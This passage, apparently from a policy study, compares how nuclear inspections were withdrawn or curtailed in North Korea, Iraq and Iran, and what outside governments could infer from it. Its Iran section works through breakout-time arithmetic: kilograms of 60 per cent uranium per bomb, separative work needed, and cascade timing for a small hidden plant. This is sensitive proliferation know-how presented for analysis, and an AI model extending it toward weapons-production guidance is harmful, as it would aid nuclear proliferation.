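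The Council tightened its sanctions on 12 June. North Korea responded that it would use all newly separated plutonium for weapons and begin enriching uranium, according to the UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011). The Council had acted much faster than in 2003, but it was punishing the rocket launch and the test rather than the expulsion.

North Korea later said it had finished the reprocessing. A senior official at Yongbyon told Hecker in November 2010 that the centre had unloaded the reactor, reprocessed the fuel and delivered the product to the military "for weaponization". Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, accepted that the reprocessing had happened, though no inspector was there to confirm it. He estimated North Korea's total stock at 24 to 42 kg of plutonium, enough for four to eight simple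 bombs.

### What the order revealed

Other governments learned little from the expulsion about whether North Korea wanted nuclear weapons, which was already close to certain after it exploded a device in 2006. North Korea also openly announced its plan to reprocess when it ordered the inspectors out. Expelling them made that announcement more credible, because North Korea was giving up the energy aid and talks that their presence had helped to secure.

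Other governments' time to stop a first North Korean bomb had run out years earlier. They could still hope to prevent the separation of another 7 to 10 kg of plutonium and any production after that. The expulsion did not make the May test possible, because North Korea already held plutonium outside the inspectors' reach and could have tested a device while they were still watching Yongbyon. Its threat of 29 April was a far more specific warning of the test than the expulsion.

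Other governments had to judge whether North Korea would reverse itself, as it had six months earlier. In 2008 it had wanted one concession that Washington could make in a day, and it had let the inspectors stay while it waited. In 2009 it sent them home at once, left the talks and demanded an apology that the Council was very unlikely to give. These differences suggested a longer break, although a government trying to win larger concessions might have done the same.

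Events inside North Korea may also have contributed to the expulsion. Its leader, Kim Jong Il, had reportedly fallen seriously ill in August 2008. In April 2009 North Korea changed its constitution to make "military-first" a guiding principle, and the UN Panel of Experts cited analysts who thought that problems such as the succession could make the regime more dependent on the army. This is only circumstantial evidence that North Korea would have expelled the inspectors without the Council's statement. Better evidence of an earlier plan emerged at Yongbyon in 2010.

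### The centrifuge plant

On 12 November 2010 North Korean engineers took Hecker and two Stanford University colleagues to a building at the fuel fabrication plant. Hecker had been inside it in February 2008, when it held disabled machinery for making metal fuel rods. North Korea had since rebuilt the interior completely. From an observation deck he looked down on two halls, each about 50 metres long and filled with rows of centrifuges. He had long believed that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but had expected only a few small cascades.

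The chief process engineer said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and was already enriching uranium to an average of 3.5 per cent. The uranium was meant to fuel a small power reactor that North Korea had begun to build nearby. He put the plant's capacity at 8,000 separative work units a year, a measure of how much uranium-235 a plant can separate from uranium-238. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. He calculated that such a plant could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, or up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium if its cascades were rearranged. The latter is more than the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb.

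Hecker thought the plant was designed mainly for civilian power, because restarting the old reactor would have been a quicker way to get more bomb material. He was more worried that North Korea might have a similar plant elsewhere. An inspector or an instrument in the building could easily have shown whether the plant was making reactor fuel or bomb material, but by then the IAEA had neither in the country.

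Hecker's hosts said construction had begun in April 2009 and ended only a few days before his visit. That would be about 19 months, whereas Iran, by his account, had taken about 20 years to procure, build and run a plant of this kind. North Korea must have done much of the work earlier and somewhere else. The UN Panel of Experts also thought North Korea might have developed much of the programme before the first sanctions in 2006.

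The IAEA also found older signs of North Korea's enrichment work, according to Albright and Brannan's *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (2011). The centrifuges resembled a design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied to other countries. Uranium gas that Khan's network shipped to Libya in 2001 had "very likely" come from North Korea, which suggests that North Korea could already make the material that centrifuges need.

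The enrichment programme had therefore advanced in secret long before the expulsion, probably even while inspectors were working at Yongbyon. But North Korea could hardly have put centrifuges in this building while the inspectors were there, because they had the right to enter any part of the fuel fabrication plant. If the April date is correct, builders started in the same month the inspectors left. This suggests that North Korea had planned the project before its quarrel with the Council, although the date relies on what its own engineers said.

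Satellites later showed only the building's blue roof, about 120 metres long. Other governments learned what was inside because North Korea chose to show it. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that North Korea had picked Yongbyon so that it could display the plant. That fits less well with Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, which reports that foreign ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, about the plant at Yongbyon earlier that month.

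North Korea had also given some public notice. Officials reminded Hecker that in April 2009 they had announced plans to build a reactor and make its fuel themselves, and complained that "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker".

With the inspectors gone, other governments had no view of this building, but inspectors at Yongbyon would not have found a plant elsewhere in the country. If they had stayed, North Korea might have built its centrifuge halls at another site.

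### Watching from outside

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009. It follows the programme through satellite images and open sources, such as photographs in the state media. Outside analysts use similar methods, and inferred from steam at Yongbyon, for example, that North Korea was reprocessing fuel again in 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) suggests that this yielded 4 to 6 kg of plutonium but calls the amount uncertain. Reprocessing plants also need steam to treat waste after separating the plutonium, so steam alone does not show how far the work has gone.

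Enrichment is harder to follow from above, as a newer building at Yongbyon showed. The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* reports that the IAEA saw construction begin in December 2024 and the exterior finished in May 2025. BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Grossi still described the building by its outward resemblance to an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

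North Korea then published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, visiting an enrichment plant in June. The agency compared them with satellite images and, in its report of 28 August 2026, identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. The building had centrifuges on both floors and room for up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). If those cascades are about as large as the six that Hecker saw, it could hold more than 9,000 centrifuges. The agency identified the plant 15 months after the exterior was complete, and only with the help of pictures that North Korea had chosen to release.

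In the same report, the agency noted signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had started operating in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. On 18 November Grossi told the agency's board that North Korea was also enlarging the plant it had shown to Hecker. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) quotes him as saying that work on the latest extension had begun in mid-September and the outside was complete by late October. The private research service NK Pro had reported the work in September, according to Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026).

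## Iraq, 1998–2003: inspectors gone and no breakout

Iraq had no UN weapons inspectors from December 1998 to November 2002, and most American intelligence agencies concluded that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003 found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. North Korea, by contrast, went on separating plutonium and building enrichment plants after inspectors left.

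Iraq had accepted inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer explained in a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2023) that inspectors had the right to "go everywhere and look at everything". The Council had imposed sweeping sanctions when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and it would lift them only if Iraq disarmed.

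### What the inspectors had accounted for

Iraq had secretly worked on enriching uranium before the war, and the full scope of its weapons work became apparent only after its defeat, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Iraq then declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles but hid its nuclear and biological programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, used captured documents and interviews with imprisoned officials to reconstruct what happened next. According to its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the inspections were more thorough than Iraq's leaders had expected. In July 1991 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons industries, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons.

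Iraq did not document this destruction, so it could not prove it later. UNSCOM could estimate what Iraq had made or imported and count what was left, but it could not check what Iraq had destroyed. It therefore could not tell whether a missing warhead had been scrapped in 1991 or was still hidden.

Iraq's behaviour made it seem more likely that it was hiding something. On 1 July 1995, after what UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* calls "irrefutable evidence", Iraq admitted for the first time that it had made biological agents, but it denied having put them into weapons. It had to withdraw that denial after Kamil fled to Jordan in August. Officials then led inspectors to Kamil's chicken farm, where they had stacked boxes of weapons documents so that he would take the blame for hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them.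 UNSCOM recorded that Iraq did not admit until May 1997 that it had used some of its equipment to make the nerve agent VX.

Even so, the inspectors had achieved a great deal by 1998. They had supervised the destruction of Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1996 and of large amounts of chemical weapons equipment in 1997, and they were monitoring nearly 200 sites with possible biological uses. The IAEA (2003) recalled that by October 1997 it had a "coherent picture" of the secret nuclear programme. The Survey Group later judged that Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons by the mid-1990s. The questions still open in 1998 mainly concerned chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles.

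### How the inspections ended

On 13 November 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave immediately. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, withdrew most of the others and kept a skeleton staff in Baghdad. Russia negotiated a settlement a week later, and the full team resumed inspections on 22 November, according to UNSCOM.

In December, Iraq declared Saddam's palaces off limits. In January 1998 it also blocked a team led by the American inspector Scott Ritter and called him a spy, which Americans rejected, according to Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad in February and obtained access to eight presidential sites under special procedures.

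Two discoveries ended this truce. Laboratories found traces of VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical agents, although later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. On 18 July inspectors at air force headquarters found a document on Iraq's use of chemical munitions in its 1980s war with Iran, and Iraqi officials seized it from the chief inspector's hands. In early August Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, demanded that Butler certify Iraq as disarmed, and Butler refused.

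Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM and the IAEA on 5 August, and on 31 October it halted all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring. Butler told the Security Council on 4 November that he could no longer offer any assurance that Iraq was complying, according to UNSCOM. On 14 November, under threat of American air strikes, Iraq reversed its decision and the inspectors went back to work. A month later Butler reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress. He wrote of "clear evidence" that Iraq had emptied suspected sites before his teams arrived, according to Inter Press Service. The UN then withdrew the inspectors, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes. On 19 December Iraq declared that UNSCOM would never return.

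The UN withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, ahead of the bombing, though politicians and journalists have often said that Iraq expelled them. Iraq had expelled only the American inspectors, a year earlier. The withdrawal itself was therefore not evidence of Iraq's intentions. Any such evidence had to come from Iraq's refusal to cooperate in autumn 1998 and its refusal to readmit inspectors afterwards.

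On the second day of the bombing, Saddam had his ruling council pass a resolution cancelling every obligation to the UN that Iraq had accepted since 1991. His secretary told the Survey Group that only three copies of the resolution existed and that no action followed. Although Iraq had secretly renounced its obligations, it did not begin a nuclear breakout.

### Four years without inspectors and the estimate of 2002

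The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq refused to admit it for almost three years. According to the Arms Control Association, UN experts had already warned that keeping inspectors out would increase the risk of Iraq restarting its weapons programmes and would undermine the assessments inspectors worked from. The second part of the warning proved correct. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that American agencies had no human sources of their own in Iraq reporting on these weapons after 1998.

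In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. They acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many important points, but attributed this to Iraqi concealment and judged that they were seeing only part of what Iraq was doing. Most of them thought Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme around the time the inspectors left. They expected it could make a bomb by 2007 to 2009, or within a year if it obtained the fissile material abroad.

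The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It found no persuasive evidence of a coherent nuclear effort and refused to assume that one had begun just because the inspectors had left. The table compares the majority's judgments with the Survey Group's findings two years later.

| Programme | American estimate, October 2002 | Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Restarted around December 1998 | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
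| Chemical | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agents in stock | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Biological | Active, and mostly larger than before the Gulf War | Abandoned in late 1995 |
| Missiles | Perhaps a few dozen hidden Scud-type missiles, and newer ones that exceeded the range limit | No Scud-type missiles after 1991, but newer ones that exceeded the limit |

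National technical means did little to correct these errors. Iraq regularly moved air-defence equipment between sites to protect it from cruise missiles, and guards drove around sensitive buildings to protect Saddam. The Survey Group thought these movements had made it hard for Western agencies to tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or taking ordinary security measures. It closely examined the Musayyib ammunition depot, which analysts had considered the most likely chemical weapons store, and found that there had been no chemical weapons activity there.

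### What the inspectors and the Survey Group found

Under threat of war, Iraq let inspectors return on 27 November 2002. By 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which it had never visited. Its teams arrived without notice and got in promptly in virtually all cases, according to Scoop, which covered their work up to the end of February. They also made Iraq start destroying its Al Samud II missiles, which had flown up to 183 km.

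ElBaradei told the Security Council in January that the IAEA's inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He thought they could give credible assurance "within the next few months" that there was none, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). On 7 March, after 218 IAEA inspections, he reported that there was still no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had restarted work on nuclear weapons. He said that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, according to Dawn. He also rejected the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to make centrifuges, which the October estimate had treated as important evidence. Blix told the same meeting that the remaining disarmament questions would take months to settle, not weeks or years, according to the United Nations. The inspectors left ten days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

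Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's final work, presented its findings to the US Senate on 6 October 2004. The group found that Iraq's ability to rebuild a nuclear programme had steadily decayed after 1991, as had its scientists' knowledge. It found no old weapons that would have mattered in a war, but it left open the possibility that a few remained because it could not account for every biological bomb or search all of Iraq's huge stock of ordinary munitions.

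The inspectors' departure did make some difference. Iraq sped up its missile work after 1998, designed missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, and imported at least 380 rocket engines. It also bought equipment with both civilian and military uses that inspectors would have restricted. In 1999 Saddam asked his minister of military industrialisation, Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, how long it would take to build a production line for chemical agents. Huwaysh told him that mustard gas would take six months. Saddam never raised the matter with him again.

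### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Saddam's main aim from 1991 was to escape sanctions while keeping the expertise to rebuild his weapons later. He could have tried to get the sanctions lifted by cooperating fully, but each confession gave the inspectors more to investigate. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that the sanctions were unlikely to be removed whether Iraq revealed more or kept denying. When Iraq handed over the chicken farm documents, for example, UNSCOM concluded that the highest levels of the government had deceived it and began to search the offices of senior officials.

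By 1998 Saddam also needed the inspectors' approval less. From late 1996 the UN allowed Iraq to sell oil to buy food and other supplies, and revenue from this programme rose from $4.2 billion in 1997 to $17.9 billion in 2000. Iraq earned billions more through illegal trade. Saddam told his ministers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". RFE/RL's *1998 In Review* (1998) observed that he threatened to end cooperation to put pressure on the UN, while the Security Council insisted that sanctions would stay until the inspectors had finished.

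Saddam also feared for his life. A former official told the Survey Group that Saddam was convinced the inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. When a team came to a Ba'th Party headquarters in late 1998, he ordered his staff to keep the inspectors out so that nobody would learn where he was. This refusal looked the same to the inspectors as an attempt to protect a weapons store.

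Saddam's fear of spies had some basis. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. He based this on classified documents and interviews with US government employees. The Intercept (2015) argues that the United States routinely abused the inspections to learn military secrets, which it used to target Iraq's forces and try to overthrow Saddam. This gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors away from palaces and military headquarters even if it had no forbidden weapons there. It does not show that most inspectors were spies or that their findings about weapons were wrong.

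Iraq also spied on the inspectors, bugging their hotel rooms, trying to recruit them, and using coded radio messages to warn sites that they were coming. Some of the secrets Iraq protected had nothing to do with existing weapons of mass destruction. Officials withheld the air force document partly because they feared Iran would use it to claim compensation for chemical attacks in the 1980s. In 2002 Huwaysh told his managers to hide records of illegal purchases of conventional arms.

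The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had chemical or biological weapons. He reportedly compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable the whole arm, because they would expose Iraq's weakness. He left his own generals unsure too, and their morale fell when he told them in December 2002 that they would have to fight without such weapons.

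It is less certain that this bluff was deliberate policy. The evidence comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution, and one of Saddam's closest associates said he had never discussed deception as a policy. Iraqi leaders in these years also saw Iran more as a long-term danger than an immediate one. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation does not require a bluff, since Iraq had reason to withhold information regardless of Iran. She also emphasises Saddam's difficulty controlling his subordinates. Huwaysh's organisation, for instance, hid purchases from the Iraqi office responsible for enforcing the UN's rules.

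### Whether the suspicion was reasonable

The Survey Group thought that relations with the inspectors would probably have broken down in 1998 whether or not Iraq still had forbidden weapons. If so, Iraq was about as likely to end access without a secret programme as with one, and the end of access should hardly have changed anyone's view of how likely such a programme was. The October 2002 estimate nevertheless dated the restart of Iraq's nuclear programme to the inspectors' departure, although their departure was poor evidence of a restart.

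Governments nevertheless had good reason to be suspicious before the inspectors left. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and a biological one until 1995. In September 1997 inspectors filmed Iraqi guards burning documents and dumping ash into a river. The White House later listed the incident among many examples of obstruction. Two Iraqi scientists recalled Kamil telling a large audience of weapons scientists in 1993 that their programmes would resume and expand once UNSCOM left. Several of Saddam's officials believed he would have rebuilt the programmes once sanctions ended. A government that considered all this in 2001 could reasonably have feared that Iraq would use the inspectors' absence to restart its programmes.

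By March 2003 the fear of an Iraqi breakout should have weakened, at least for nuclear weapons. The IAEA had a coherent account of the old programme, and its inspectors had found no new one in three months of renewed inspections. Iraq's history still justified keeping inspectors there, and Resolution 1441 gave them access to any site. But the United States did not give them the months that Blix and ElBaradei had asked for.

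Scholars disagree about how much the mistaken estimates contributed to the war. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have quickly shifted power in Iraq's favour. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) contrasts this kind of explanation with the view of historians that the United States was mainly trying to preserve and extend its dominance. If those historians are right, better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion.

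Saddam told his ministers in the autumn of 2002 that the inspectors would find nothing because Iraq had nothing. Huwaysh, who ran the country's weapons industries, knew of no forbidden programmes, but the American threats made him wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him. He could not understand why the United States would threaten Iraq so openly unless it had irrefutable information.

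## Iran, 2021 to June 2025: monitoring removed in steps

Between February 2021 and September 2023 Iran cut back international monitoring of its nuclear programme several times, but it never ordered all the inspectors to leave. In May 2025 they could still weigh the uranium Iran was enriching at its declared plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges it had built. Because Iran had reduced access in steps, other governments had to judge which step, if any, to treat as a warning.

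### The 2015 deal and its collapse

Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors could visit the sites where Iran produced and stored nuclear material. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, let them see much more. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material. The agency could also track uranium ore concentrate, check how many centrifuge rotors Iran made, monitor stored centrifuges, and enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow on any day it asked. An online monitor at Natanz measured the enrichment of the gas as it flowed. Iran limited its stock of enriched uranium gas to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent,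 and in return the other parties lifted economic sanctions.

President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal, and he reimposed sanctions. Iran waited a year before it began to drop its commitments. In July 2019 it enriched uranium above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, and that November it started enriching at Fordow, which the deal had ruled out. But it left the monitoring in place. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer accept limits on its nuclear operations but would cooperate with the inspectors "as in the past", according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

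Iran's policy on monitoring changed after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, reportedly by Israel. In December, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end inspections beyond ordinary safeguards unless the United States lifted sanctions by 23 February 2021. The law was meant to make the United States move faster, according to Davenport (2021), in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*.

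### Sealed recordings and the Karaj workshop

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and all the JCPOA's extra monitoring measures. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Grossi objected that this rule was part of Iran's ordinary safeguards obligations and that Iran could not suspend it unilaterally.

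Grossi had flown to Tehran just before the deadline and negotiated a temporary arrangement for up to three months. The agency's cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol* reported that Iran's envoy to the agency said Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and delete them otherwise. World Nuclear News' *IAEA secures 'temporary understanding' with Iran* reported that Grossi admitted his inspectors would have less access but said the arrangement saved them from "flying blind".

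The two sides extended the arrangement once, to 24 June. After it formally lapsed, Iran kept the recordings under seal instead of deleting them as it had threatened, and let inspectors keep servicing most of the equipment. The recordings could help the agency reconstruct events if the deal was revived, but the agency could not use them to detect a breakout while Iran withheld them.

On 23 June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel and took down the agency's four cameras there. Masterson (2022) reports in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* that Iran did not let inspectors examine the cameras until September, when they found that one camera's data storage unit was missing. Iran's nuclear organisation said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Iran also suggested that the attackers might have hacked the cameras, a suggestion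 Grossi called absurd. Karimi and Debre report in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* that the head of the nuclear programme presented the removal as a response to other countries' broken promises under the JCPOA.

Meanwhile Iran had restarted the workshop in August without cameras. By mid-November it had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Masterson cites. On 1 December the agency confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow with 166 advanced machines. When a reporter asked Grossi whether these had come from Karaj, he said "it would be a logical conclusion". If so, most of the centrifuges that Iran built unobserved went to a plant that inspectors regularly visited, though nobody could rule out that there were others.

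The United States threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's Board before the end of the year if Iran did not readmit the cameras. Iran agreed on 15 December, and the agency installed new ones within weeks. Iran later allowed cameras at two new workshops. This was the most substantial restoration of monitoring in the period, though the agency still could not watch the recordings and had no footage from the months without cameras.

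### Twenty-seven cameras and a four-week deadline

On 8 June 2022 the Board censured Iran by 30 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions, for failing to explain uranium traces at three undeclared sites. The traces dated from a secret programme before 2003. The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the equipment that went beyond ordinary safeguards. From 9 to 11 June inspectors took down 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and stored them under seal in Iran, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). About 40 cameras required by ordinary safeguards stayed in place, World Nuclear News reported in *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Gambrell (2022) noted in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* that Iran also planned two more cascades of advanced centrifuges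 at Natanz.

Grossi warned on 9 June that failure to restore the equipment within three to four weeks would be "a fatal blow" to reviving the JCPOA, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. The deadline concerned the agency's records rather than the time Iran needed to make a bomb. The IAEA's written report, *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), was more cautious. The agency wrote that after a short gap it "may still be able" to check Iran's declarations against the stored data, but after a longer one it would need much stricter inspections.

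Grossi said the agency knew the capacity of Iran's workshops, so it could estimate what they had produced during a short gap. Such an estimate becomes less reliable as the gap grows. At the rate reported from Karaj in 2021, about 170 centrifuges in three months, a four-week gap would leave the agency uncertain about some 50 machines, less than a third of a cascade. A three-year gap would raise that to about 2,000, or a dozen cascades. These figures give only a sense of scale, because they assume that one workshop kept up a rate reported by one newspaper, and because Iran openly installed many centrifuges in those years.

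The cameras were still not back when the deadline passed in early July. On 7 September the agency reported that it would now need all of Iran's records, additional inspections and proof that the stored recordings were complete. Even with these, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges. By May 2024 the IAEA (2024) said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate. A year later it said it could not restore that continuity.

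Grossi was therefore right about the records. It is less clear that removing the cameras ended the attempt to revive the JCPOA, because the talks had already stalled in April. DW's *Iran removes nuclear site monitoring cameras* (2022) reports that Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, also accused Iran of making demands unrelated to the deal. Grossi's warning did not mean that a bomb was four weeks away.

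### Experienced inspectors barred

In March 2023 Iran agreed to allow some additional monitoring voluntarily, but progress stopped in May. In September Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, told Grossi not to expect more until other countries lifted sanctions, according to Davenport (2023) in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

That month Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who specialised in enrichment. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement permitted it. Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* noted that days earlier the United States, Britain, France and Germany had led a call at the Board for Iran to cooperate. Iran's foreign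 ministry said it was retaliating for those countries' "political abuses", according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

Iran could weaken the inspections by excluding experienced inspectors, without closing any plant to the rest. It still accepted 124 inspectors in May 2025, but that number is a poor guide to the effect of the exclusions, because someone who has spent years inside an enrichment plant is more likely than a newcomer to notice an unusual pipe or valve.

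### What inspectors could still see

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 31 May 2025, lists when the agency was last able to check each part of the programme.

| Part of the programme | Last check |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at Fordow | 28 May 2025 |
| Enrichment at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Stocks of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 |
| Online enrichment monitor at Natanz | June 2022 |
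| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 |
| Production of uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |

The agency had verified all the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent at these plants since April 2021, when Iran began enriching to that level. It relied on Iranian estimates only for a small part of the total stock, mainly material still inside the machines. In a reply that the IAEA circulated in 2025, Iran defended itself by arguing that the NPT did not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent and that its stock was fully under the agency's monitoring. Both points were broadly correct about the declared plants.

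The main worry was that Iran would make bomb material at a plant it had not declared. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* judged that Iran would probably use secret plants, because the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt at the known ones. A secret plant would need centrifuges, uranium and a site. Inspectors still monitored the known plants, but since February 2021 they had been unable to check how many centrifuges Iran was making or how much ore concentrate it had. They had also lost the right to visit undeclared places under the Additional Protocol. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1 as well, so it no longer gave early notice of new plants.

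Iran had earlier begun building the Fordow enrichment plant in secret to make weapons-grade uranium from low-enriched uranium produced at Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Western intelligence discovered the site, and Iran put it under safeguards after it was publicly exposed in 2009. The discovery shows that intelligence agencies can find a hidden plant, but it doesn't show how many they would miss. American officials said in 2024 that they could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. Neither they nor the IAEA had publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

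### How breakout time fell

While Iran was reducing the monitoring, it was also shortening its breakout time. The Congressional Research Service and its earlier reports give these American estimates:

| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the JCPOA | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the JCPOA | At least 1 year |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| March 2023 | About 10 to 15 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

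General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, gave the March 2023 estimate, which is longer than the previous one even though Iran's stock had grown in the meantime. The officials had probably made different assumptions about how Iran would carry out a breakout. The Arms Control Association calculated in *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* that by late 2024 Iran could make enough for five or six bombs in less than two weeks.

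Breakout time had already fallen to about a week when the 27 cameras were removed. Iran had achieved this mainly at declared plants, by stockpiling more uranium, enriching it further and running better centrifuges. Even if Iran had shipped the uranium abroad and dismantled the machines, its engineers would have kept what they had learned, as CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* points out. State Department officials accepted that even a full return to the JCPOA would no longer restore a breakout time of one year.

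The stock of 60 per cent uranium explains most of the later estimates. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so the amount of 60 per cent uranium that holds this much is:

25 kg ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42 kg

In November 2023 Iran had 128 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. At 42 kg per bomb, that was enough for about three bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 17 May 2025 it had 408.6 kg, enough for more than nine. The stock had grown by 133.8 kg in the previous 14 weeks, or roughly one bomb's worth a month. These figures slightly overstate the number of bombs because further enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contained 20 per cent uranium-235, Iran would need about 49 kg per bomb and would have had enough for eight.

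Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when a plant separates a little uranium-235 from a great deal of uranium-238. By the standard formula, making one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Making it from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, with waste at 20 per cent, takes about 60 units. The centrifuges that North Korean engineers described to Hecker in 2010 would each do 4 units a year. A single cascade of 170 such machines could therefore do those 60 units in about five weeks, not counting setup time, and Iran's best centrifuges were more capable.

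The hidden plant that other governments feared could therefore be very small if Iran moved part of its 60 per cent stock there. Inspectors would discover the loss when they next checked the stock, but they might not know where the uranium had gone. If Iran instead started from undeclared ore, nothing would be missing from the declared stock to warn inspectors, but the work would be harder to hide. Iran would need a secret plant to turn the ore into gas, and either thousands of centrifuges or years of work with fewer.

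To turn this material into a bomb, Iran would also have had to make the metal parts and surround them with explosives that compress them evenly. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that these steps would take about a year. Milley said "several months" in 2023 without explaining his assumptions. IAEA reports indicated that Iran lacked a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system. *What Steps Must Iran Take to Construct Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimates that Iran could master uranium metal production in weeks, but this is only one of the steps.

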